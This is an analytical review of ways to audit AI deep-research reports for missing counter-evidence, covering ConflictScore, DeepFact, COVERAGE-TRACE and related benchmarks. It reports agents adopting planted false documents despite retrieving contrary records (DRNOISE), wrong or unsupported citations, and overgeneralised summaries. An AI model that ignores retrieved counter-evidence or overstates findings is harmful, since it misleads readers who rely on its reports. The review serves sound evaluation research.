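Because one contrary statement is enough to pass, a long answer has more chances to pass than a short one. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements and Gemini's 24, so length may explain some of the gap between their one-sided rates. Despite their length, more than half of GPT-5's debate answers had no statement on one of the two sides.

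The wording of the questions also matters. One of them is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A user who asks this has requested arguments for one position, and a system that provides only those has followed the request. Whether it should also mention the other side depends on what users need, and the researchers rely on their user study, in which participants wanted balanced answers to opinionated questions.

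The metric can unfairly penalize answers to settled questions. An accurate answer to "Why does smoking cause lung cancer?" need not include a case against the link, but the formula counts it as one-sided, so an answer with false balance would score better. ProCon's questions are contentious by design, which limits the problem within this test set. An auditor who applied the metric to other topics would first have to decide which questions are open.

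Another limit for research syntheses is that the researchers calculated one-sidedness only for the debate questions, so the results do not measure how often the answers to the 135 expert questions left out contrary studies.

Two examples in the appendix suggest a more informative test. GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban when asked why we should ban bottled water, and against one when asked why we should not. An auditor could compare the source lists of two such answers. If the second answer cites relevant studies that contradict the first and are missing from its list, the system was able to find that evidence but left it out. The comparison would expose some omissions without an independent search of the literature, but it would not reveal studies that the system misses under both wordings.

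### Sources that are listed but never cited

YouChat's deep research answers listed 57 sources on average and left about two thirds of them uncited. An auditor would then have around 38 documents per answer to check for contrary results. Many may be duplicates or irrelevant pages, so a high share of uncited sources is only a reason to read them and doesn't show that the answer omitted counter-evidence.

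GPT-5's deep research mode cited every source it listed. It may have used everything it found, or its website may show only the sources cited in the text. We cannot tell which from the list, because it is not the same as the set of sources the system retrieved. DeepTRACE cannot detect a trial that the system never found, or one that it retrieved and rejected without listing.

High citation thoroughness also doesn't show that an answer has included counter-evidence. The denominator counts only pairs in which a source supports a statement, so an answer can reach 100% by citing every listed source that supports each of its statements.

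### Real links to the wrong papers

Citation tracing is still worth doing because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, which AI agents try to answer by searching medical and scientific databases. Jeong checked whether the records cited by three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, exist and whether they support the models' claims.

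Only about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, pointed to records that did not exist. An LLM judge then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the claims they were attached to, mostly using titles and abstracts. It judged that 37.4% fully supported their claims, 46.7% partially supported them and 15.9% did not support them. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure of 91% for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness and named the correct trial, but its link led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

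The 15.9% figure depends heavily on the judge. With a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, as judge, it was 10.6%. A person without medical training also checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had rejected or disagreed about. That person found 6 of them unsupported, while the first model found 18 and the second found 11. Experts have not yet checked the sample. The audit also did not cover the strongest commercial agents, although Jeong tested three of them on other parts of the benchmark.

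The large group of citations with partial support may include contrary evidence. Jeong had 25 of these citations judged again under a stricter rule, which rejected a source if it was only loosely related, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Ten of the 25 then counted as unsupported. He does not report how many pointed in the wrong direction. Citing such a source as support is what Greenberg called citation diversion, and a judge that accepts the source as partial support will miss it.

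Jeong also found that failed downloads can distort an audit. His first count treated temporary server errors as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. He corrected this by recording each lookup as found, not found or temporarily unavailable. DeepTRACE's unreadable pages need similar care, because a source that the auditor couldn't open may still support the claim.

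Citations to the wrong paper were a poor guide to the quality of the rest of an answer. Among 879 answers, those with such a citation were about as likely as the others to meet the benchmark's requirement that claims rest on real evidence (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). Given this result, an auditor should not expect wrong citations to reveal which studies are missing.

To check for missing caveats, Jeong has a model write a checklist for each question before any grading. One question asks whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered clinical trials for the disease, so an answer that leaves this out loses points even if all its citations are accurate. Jeong selected 656 hard questions because GLM-5.1 and the other two models had failed them,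 so low scores are expected. On these questions, GLM-5.1 scored 32.5% for mentioning key facts but only 5.5% for acknowledging uncertainties and gaps.

The model that writes the checklist sees an AI-written reference answer as background. Jeong does not use the citations in these answers as a standard, because when he examined about 360 of them, roughly 74% did not support the claim. A caveat missing from the reference answer may still be missing from the checklist.

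### Claims that the cited source supports and other studies contradict

A source can fully support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines support more strictly for claims in deep research reports. A sentence counts as supported only if at least one source backs every factual part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part.

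Two of their examples show the difference. Both come from SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts.

- One claim is that CHEK2, a gene, is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also mentions a rare mutation with an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15). The claim is broader than its own source allows, so careful citation tracing could catch the error.
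- The other claim is that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports this, with a relative risk of 0.83 for current users. Newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. An auditor who reads only the cited abstract has no way of knowing about them.

In the ADHD case, the claim and the newer findings could both be true, because the claim is about serious events while the newer studies include conditions such as high blood pressure. But a reader who wants to know whether the drugs are safe for the heart needs both findings.

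Huang and colleagues built a verification agent, DeepFact-Eval, to find such conflicts. It reads the whole report to understand the claim in context, plans searches, retrieves documents through Google and summarises them. It then uses detailed questions to check each document for points the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, up to a limit of two rounds, before giving a verdict and its reasons.

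Testing the agent required claims with reliable labels, which were difficult to get. The researchers asked PhD students to check reports in their own specialties, which included 143 hidden claims with known answers. The researchers had falsified 120 of these. The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the falsified ones. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds in which the students reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. The agents sometimes misled the students, but far more often their evidence corrected a mistake. Specialists seem able to weigh contrary evidence much better when someone shows it to them than when they have to find it themselves.

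Excluding the falsified claims, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were contradicted or inconclusive. This is probably higher than the rate for whole reports, because the researchers deliberately sampled important claims and claims that an automatic checker had flagged. The figure also combines claims that other sources refute with claims that have too little evidence, so it does not measure how often the reports ignored contrary studies.

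DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of the test claims. The best of the other research agents reached 69.1%, and the best of the older fact-checkers, which work mainly from short search excerpts, reached 58.5%. DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 per claim, so checking all 142 statements in an average GPT-5 deep research answer would cost around $165. A version that checks ten related claims together costs $0.21 per claim and is 76.3% accurate.

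In the nasal spray example, DeepFact-Eval could flag the sentence "The spray reduces the number of attacks" if its searches found the Pune trial or another contrary study. It should not flag "In the Quito trial, patients on the spray had fewer attacks", which is true whatever the other trials found. A report made up of such narrow sentences could pass every check and still leave out all the contrary trials, and readers would still conclude that the spray reduces attacks.

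## Checking each claim against every retrieved document with ConflictScore

DeepFact-Eval searches the web for studies that contradict a report. Some counter-evidence may already be among the documents that the agent retrieved but did not mention. An auditor who has all the retrieved documents can use ConflictScore to find claims that some of them support and others contradict.

### Why older factuality scores miss conflicts

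Many factuality scores follow the design of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It splits a text into atomic claims, each a single factual statement, and calculates the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. For each claim, it retrieves relevant passages, puts them all into one prompt and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false.

This works well as long as the passages agree. If two passages support a claim and two contradict it, the model still has to give a single answer, and an answer of "true" doesn't show that any passages contradicted the claim. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that one supporting document may then be enough for a claim to pass.

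Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their definition assumes that the knowledge source does not contradict itself, and they warn that the score does not apply where texts often conflict. They tested it on biographies using Wikipedia, which mostly meets the assumption, but the literature on a medical treatment often doesn't. Two years later, in *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the software for open models. They kept both the assumption and the single verdict, which the model bases on the five most relevant passages.

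### Three labels and two scores

ConflictScore also starts from atomic claims, but it checks each claim against each document separately:

1. A language model lists the individual claims in the report.
2. For every pair of a claim and a document, an LLM judge chooses one of three labels: supports, contradicts or irrelevant. It also copies out the passage most relevant to the claim, so an auditor can check the label.
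3. The software counts the labels and calculates two scores.

The labels form an evidence map, a table of claims against documents. DeepTRACE's factual-support matrix has the same layout, but its cells hold only a 1 or a 0.

A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score, CS-C, is the share of conflicted claims. The second, CS-R, also takes into account how the documents divide:

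CS-C = conflicted claims / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both. Liu and colleagues do not explain what happens to the ratio when every document is irrelevant to a claim, which would mean dividing by zero.

Suppose the agent retrieved ten documents on the nasal spray and wrote a report that makes three claims. In this evidence map, + means a document supports the claim, – means it contradicts the claim, and 0 means it is irrelevant to the claim.

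| Claim | Quito | Osaka | Lima | Turin | Pune | Five other documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spray works in patients over 65 | + | + | – | – | 0 | 0 each | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Serious side effects are rare | + | + | + | + | – | + each | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Patients use the spray once a day | + | + | + | + | + | + each | 0/10 = 0 |

Two of the three claims are conflicted, so CS-C is 2/3, or about 0.67. CS-R is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.2. CS-C counts the even split over older patients and the nine-to-one split over side effects equally, whereas the ratios show that the first is much more contested.

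If the report had instead claimed that serious side effects are common, nine of the ten documents would contradict it. CS-C would not change, but the claim's ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A claim that all ten documents contradicted would not count as conflicted, because no document would support it. A report made up entirely of such claims would have a perfect CS-C of 0 and the worst possible CS-R of 1, so an auditor needs both scores.

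The agent could improve its scores by writing "Results in patients over 65 are mixed, with a benefit in two trials and none in two others." The judge is instructed to count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim, so all four trials would support this sentence. CS-C would fall to 1/3 and CS-R to 0.03. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to encourage reports that acknowledge disagreement.

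### How well the judge detects conflicts

To test the labels, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items consists of one claim and several documents, and the judge must decide whether the documents conflict over the claim. The table shows the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain a conflict, and recall is the share of items containing a conflict that were flagged.

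| Dataset | Items | Source of the conflict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | 798 | Passages edited to contradict the original | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| AmbigDocs | 651 | Different people or places with the same name | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ConflictingQA | 434 | Web pages that disagree on a contentious question | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MacNoise-TQA | 211 | Passages rewritten to give a false answer | 0.95 | 0.94 |
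| MacNoise-NQ | 199 | Passages rewritten to give a false answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| All | 2,293 | | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Gemini missed 127 of 1,280 conflicts and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,013 items without a conflict. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar overall scores.

An auditor would probably see more false alarms than the overall precision suggests, because the documents a research agent retrieves are usually about the same question. In every dataset except ConflictingQA, an item without a conflict pairs a claim with one supporting document and two documents about unrelated questions, so a judge has little to mistake for a contradiction. Only the 79 conflict-free items from ConflictingQA use documents about the same question. Gemini wrongly flagged 13 of these and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 23.

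Liu and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen cases of apparent judge error, about a third of the total, and traced 28 to faulty reference labels, such as answers that had gone out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradict themselves. One article, for example, reports research suggesting that cats can read human emotions but concludes that there is no evidence for it. In six cases the judge drew the wrong inference, and in five it had trouble with ambiguous names.

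Faulty answers are common in datasets of this kind. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes a manual check that found between 67 and 240 outdated or mismatched answers in 1,000 questions from each of five standard question-answering datasets. The highest count was for Natural Questions, the source of MacNoise-NQ. ConflictScore's true accuracy may therefore be higher than its measured accuracy, but the 50 cases don't show whether it is, because Liu and colleagues sampled only disagreements and would have missed any faulty label that the judge happened to match.

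### Reports on 100 contested questions

Liu and colleagues then used ConflictScore to compare how three models write about disputed subjects. They took 100 conflicting items from ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* GPT-4 wrote the dataset's questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, Wan and colleagues searched Google for pages arguing yes and pages arguing no. Two language models then labelled each page's position, and the researchers kept only the pages on which both models agreed.

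Each model received the conflicting passages and wrote a three-paragraph report. A plain prompt did not mention disagreement, while a balanced prompt asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives. The strongest prompt added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the documents agree. The table gives the average CS-C.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Strongest prompt |
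|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt. Asking GPT-5.4-Mini for balance lowered its score by only about one percentage point, and the strongest prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score. CS-R ranged from 0.14 to 0.19. If the other half of the claims had no contradicting documents, the conflicted claims would have an average ratio of about 0.3, or roughly seven supporting documents for every three contradicting ones. The models' claims seem to have mostly agreed with the majority of the retrieved documents.

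It is less clear that the models ignored the request for balance. A model that follows the strongest prompt might write, "The Quito trial reports a benefit in older patients, but the Lima trial reports none." The software may split this into two claims, and the judge may then label each trial as contradicting the claim about the other, so a balanced sentence would add two conflicted claims. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why more detailed instructions did not reliably help. They call the results suggestive, and differences of one or two points on 100 reports are too small to rank the prompts.

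*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) avoids this problem. Its judge fails a report only if the report adopts a planted false claim as its own conclusion, and passes it if it presents the evidence as conflicting, so the sentence about Quito and Lima would pass. But an auditor can apply this rule only to claims already known to be false, whereas ConflictScore can flag disputes nobody has identified yet.

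### Sending the conflicts back to the model

An auditor can also show the conflicts to the model and ask it to reconsider. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Each model first answered with ten web documents in its input. If ConflictScore found a conflict over the answer, the model received the conflicting evidence and answered again. A control condition added a warning about contradictions to the prompt but did not use ConflictScore. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

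| Model | Documents only | With a warning | With conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Among the questions with a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 171 correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 of 43 and spoiled 8 of 207. (Liu and colleagues write that fewer than 3% of correct answers became wrong, but their own table has values up to 3.86%.)

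The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the conflict labels. Models that received feedback also got a second attempt and an instruction to consider which sources are most reliable. A fairer control would include the second attempt and the instruction but not the labels.

For example, one model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several apparently authoritative documents stated that chewing gum is illegal.

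### Ways to pass without reporting the counter-evidence

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight. One badly run trial is enough to make a claim conflicted, however many sound trials support it, and CS-C counts that claim in full. Five news articles about one trial also count as five documents. A meta-analyst would give more weight to large, precise trials and count each trial once. Liu and colleagues note that users could add weights for reliability. In a first attempt, they had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, which raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 85.03% to 85.19%.

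The partial-support rule makes it easy for a report to pass with a vague hedge. Suppose the report adds its half-sentence about Turin's "more modest results" to the claim that the spray reduces attacks. A lenient judge could decide that Turin supports the added half, and Turin would then count as a supporting document even though the claim misreports it.

Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between their rule and a stricter one on 100 items. Recall was the same and precision rose from 0.98 to 1.00. However, ConflictBench consists largely of simple claims such as "Infinite scrolling is a good web design technique", which have no second half for a document to support. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about hedged sentences in reports.

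A report can also avoid a conflict by leaving out the disputed point. If the nasal spray report dropped its claim about patients over 65, CS-C would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 and CS-R from 0.2 to 0.05, but readers would no longer learn that anyone had studied older patients. The comparison of the three models has the same weakness, because the prompts asked for a report on the main subject of each question rather than an answer to the question. An auditor could catch these omissions by listing the disputed claims in advance and checking how the report handles each one.

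The result also depends on which documents the auditor supplies. When given only the five trials the original report cites, ConflictScore finds no conflict over the claim that the spray reduces attacks. When given the whole retrieved set, it flags the claim, but it still cannot take the Oslo trial into account.

Checking every claim against every retrieved document would take 14,200 judgments for a report with 142 claims and 100 documents. The judge could instead read all the documents at once, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. That would bring back the problem with FActScore's single verdict.

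### When agents retrieve the truth and report something else

ConflictScore is most useful if agents retrieve contrary evidence and then disregard it. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which this can happen. Each of its 100 tasks has one correct answer. No single business record states the answer, but an agent can work it out by combining records such as shipment logs and certificates. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer.

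The agent attempts each task twice. In the clean version, it can search the records and a large collection of background documents. The noisy version adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a false answer. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records identify Brindle Components, but the added trade publication review names Orison Fabrication.

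The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows how often the agent gave the planted false answer in the noisy version of a task it had solved in the clean version.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
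| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The researchers analysed one GPT-5.4 run in detail. In all 100 noisy tasks, the agent retrieved the false document and at least one truthful record. But it searched only 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 in the clean version, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks, compared with 45. It switched to the false answer in 68 tasks, and in only 10 of those had it retrieved a complete set. So the agent probably often stopped searching before it had enough evidence to work out the answer.

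The experiment therefore involves two different failures, which a simple formula separates:

chance of the false answer = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Here r is the chance that the agent retrieves evidence refuting the false answer before it stops, a is the chance that it gives the false answer without such evidence, and b is the chance that it gives it despite having such evidence. ConflictScore targets the cases counted in b. The experiment does not measure b across the whole benchmark, but the researchers closely read three hand-picked search records and found this failure in two.

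In one case, the agent had to find a branch with working battery storage. It chose Brookmere, although it had retrieved a record listing Brookmere's battery as under maintenance. In the other, it had to find a supplier with punctual deliveries. It chose Rook Machining, although it had retrieved proof that one of Rook's shipments was late and enough records to identify the correct supplier. Its last search before answering returned that proof again. These cases show that the failure occurs, but its frequency remains unknown because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

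GPT-5.4 did much better when it did not have to search. With all the original records and the false document in its input, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly and gave the false answer in 8. In the noisy version, a general reminder to verify the answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28, and a specific warning about summaries, with an instruction to trust the underlying records, raised it to 67. Because the second prompt identifies which source is unreliable, it may work less well against other kinds of misleading documents.

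The agent often accepted the false claim whatever its source. Among the tasks it had solved, it switched to the false answer in 84.0% when the claim came from a trade review, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. Wan and colleagues had found that adding scientific references to a page did little to convince older models, while adding a sentence that stated the page's relevance to the question helped considerably.

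Agents may do better with research literature, because the result of a contrary trial usually appears in the abstract. When the researchers replaced one of the two sets of records with a report that directly stated the truth, GPT-5.4 answered 63 noisy tasks correctly, up from 12. It still gave the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved in the clean version.

ConflictScore should be able to flag the Brookmere answer, because the planted document supports it and a single record contradicts it. The Orison claim would be harder, because the delivery records identify suppliers by code and a separate document lists Orison as V-18. A record of a late V-18 shipment contradicts the claim only if the judge also has the list of codes. ConflictScore checks one document at a time, so it would probably label both the record and the list as irrelevant. The same could happen with a trial whose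 registry entry names the number of attacks as its main outcome but whose paper reports only how long attacks lasted, because a judge would have to read the two together to detect that the main result is missing.

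## Changing a source to see whether the summary depends on it

ConflictScore can flag a claim that a retrieved document contradicts, but its labels don't show whether a particular finding in that document affected the report. An auditor can test this by changing the finding in the source and checking whether the report still fits the changed source.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) developed such a test for single facts in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The auditor keeps the summary fixed, replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary states the original fact, because the summary no longer matches the source, and should hardly change if the summary leaves the fact out.

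### From token probabilities to an omission score

Suppose a paper on the nasal spray reports fewer attacks in younger patients but no benefit in patients over 65. One summary gives both results, while another gives only the result for younger patients and so leaves out counter-evidence from a source it cites.

To score a finished summary, the auditor gives a language model the source and the summary and records the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the summary. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

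log-likelihood per token = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T keeps a long summary from scoring lower just because it is long. The values are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text.

The auditor then edits the source and scores the same summary again:

difference = log-likelihood per token with original source − log-likelihood per token with edited source

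A large positive difference suggests that the summary states the fact. Since any single replacement could be an unlucky choice, Karkehabadi and colleagues use up to three for each fact and take the average:

average difference = sum of the differences / number of replacements

The table shows how this might look for the two summaries, with invented values.

| Result for patients over 65 in the source | Summary with both results | Summary with younger patients only |
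|---|---|---|
| "no benefit" (original) | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| "a small benefit" | −1.32 | −1.10 |
| "a moderate benefit" | −1.35 | −1.11 |
| "a large benefit" | −1.38 | −1.12 |
| Average difference | 0.15 | 0.01 |

For the first summary, the typical probability of a token falls from about 30% to 26%. For the second, it stays at about 33%.

The model that calculates the probabilities does not have to be the one that wrote the summary, so an auditor could use an open model to score a report from a commercial system whose operator does not disclose token probabilities. The result would show how closely the report depends on the wording of the source, but not how the commercial system produced it.

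### Eighty pairs of meeting summaries

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a dataset of meeting transcripts. Each pair has a reference summary that includes a target fact and an edited copy that omits it. The targets include 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. In the published examples, the edited copy replaces the fact with something vaguer, such as "a large share" of schools instead of "nearly three quarters". The test is therefore closer to the softened account of the Turin trial than to leaving a study out entirely. As in tests of AI judges with planted omissions, the researchers knew exactly what was missing.

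They measure performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Change to the source | Falcon-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact replaced once | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Average over several replacements | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
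| Replacement from a different example | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| Target fact deleted | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
| Corrected for rewording (76 pairs) | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.624 |

The best text-only baseline reached 0.640. It uses DeBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether the summary implies the target fact. The largest model named among the baselines is Qwen2.5-14B, so the comparison doesn't show whether COVERAGE-TRACE would beat a frontier model that reads the summary and looks for the fact.

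The controls suggest that the score responds to the right part of the source. When the researchers shuffled the replacements among the examples, AUROC fell almost to chance, and deleting an unrelated passage had no useful effect. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it, so an auditor could often delete the fact instead of inventing a plausible alternative.

An automatic check found defects in 12 of the benchmark's 80 pairs, including cases in which the source stated the target fact twice and the researchers had changed only one copy. Without those 12 pairs, AUROC for the averaged score was 0.749 to 0.821. The check also identified 16 cases that a person still needs to review.

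### When only the wording changes

The most serious limit of COVERAGE-TRACE is that its score also reacts to wording. Karkehabadi and colleagues replaced words in the source with others of the same meaning, which should not affect a score that tracks facts. The summaries' probabilities still changed, and they tended to change more in cases where a new fact also had a large effect (correlation 0.355).

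The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average effect of a rewording from the effect of a changed fact. The four AUROC values fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, below the 0.640 that DeBERTa achieved from the summary and the target fact alone. The corrected figures exclude four pairs that had no usable rewording. After correction, the method has no clear advantage over the simpler check. Much of its apparent success may come from summaries that repeat the source's words.

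One of the paper's examples is less convincing than these averages. Changing "simple" to "complex" in a source lowered the probability of the complete summary more than that of the edited one, with a gap of 0.046 per token. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" gave a gap of −0.006. Karkehabadi and colleagues present this as a rewording that reverses the order of the two summaries, but a score based on meaning should give roughly this result, a gap close to zero.

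Rewording is an even bigger problem for string matching, which checks whether words from the source appear in the summary. If the source reports "no benefit" and the summary says that the spray "did not help", a string matcher will count the fact as missing. On the 80 pairs, an exact match for the target fact gave an AUROC of 0.512, barely better than guessing. Counting how many of the fact's words appear in the summary gave 0.609.

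String matching can also fail in the opposite direction, because a summary can keep most of a sentence's words but lose the qualifier. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reports that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. It kept the drug, the patients and the benefit, but omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass index.

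A citation on that sentence would lead to the correct paper, and a lenient judge could accept the paper as support. But the summary omits the most important result for a reader who wants to know whether the drug also helps with weight.

### How often summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI-written summaries from ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

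- It describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It uses the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommends an action.

Two researchers classified the texts, and a third checked 100 of them without knowing which were AI-written. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion under three prompts. Only 20 of the 100 original abstracts contained one.

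| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all abstract summaries, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple request. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness of the output.

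Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a research digest for physicians. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the expert summaries had (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

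The rates do not measure how often a summary loses counter-evidence, because changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a generalisation even if the summary keeps every result and limit. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. They judged summaries against the original text, which is reasonable for a user who asked only for a summary.

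No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with later models. The closest later evidence points in a similar direction. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether a shoulder operation improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it noted that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

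*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result, in which GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 wrote summaries of a medical consensus statement that did not differ significantly from those of experts. That comparison did not measure overgeneralisation, and in a consensus statement experts have already weighed the evidence.

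The models may use broad wording because they overrate the credibility of broad claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including conclusions about whole categories, higher than both laypeople and experts did.

### Facts that the auditor already knows

COVERAGE-TRACE requires a target fact but provides no way to choose one. An auditor who has read the paper on the nasal spray can test whether a summary includes the result for patients over 65, but an auditor can't replace a finding from the Oslo trial without knowing that the trial exists.

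The researchers also have not shown that the method works on a synthesis of many studies. Each of their tests uses one source of at most 3,500 characters. Two difficulties seem likely with a longer report:

- Several documents may contain the same fact. If a trial's paper and a later review both report no benefit, changing the paper still leaves the review in the input, and the summary's probability may hardly fall.
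- A long report dilutes the effect. Suppose a changed fact lowers the total log-likelihood by 3. That is 0.15 per token in a summary of 20 tokens, but less than 0.001 in a report of 4,000. The auditor would probably have to score single sentences, and would then need to know where the fact ought to appear.

### Three trials, all cited

A report can include every relevant fact and still give the studies the wrong weight. Suppose three trials have tested an exercise programme for back pain. The effect in the table below is the difference in pain between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number favours exercise. The standard error shows how imprecise the estimate is. A standard error of 0.20 would be typical of a trial with about 100 participants, and 0.05 of one with about 1,600.

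| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight (1 / standard error²) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accra | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 | 5.6% |
| Bergen | 0.42 | 0.20 | 25 | 5.6% |
| Cusco | −0.05 | 0.05 | 400 | 88.9% |

An AI system reports that the programme reduced pain in two of three trials and made no clear difference in the third. It cites all three trials and describes each correctly. The plain average of the effects, (0.40 + 0.42 − 0.05) / 3 = 0.26, also favours the programme.

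The simplest standard method in meta-analysis instead weights each result by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard error squared:

weighted average = (25 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.42 − 400 × 0.05) / 450 = 0.5 / 450 ≈ 0.001

By this calculation the programme has practically no effect (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.09).

Inverse-variance weighting in this form assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect. That is doubtful here because the results differ by more than chance would normally produce. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between trials, for example because the participants or exercises differ, and this makes the weights more equal. With one common version, the DerSimonian–Laird method, Cusco's share falls to 42% and the average rises to 0.22.

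The random-effects average is close to the plain one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.58. Three trials are also too few for a good estimate of how much the true effect varies. Neither analysis supports a confident statement that the programme works, but a reader of the report could easily feel confident that it does.

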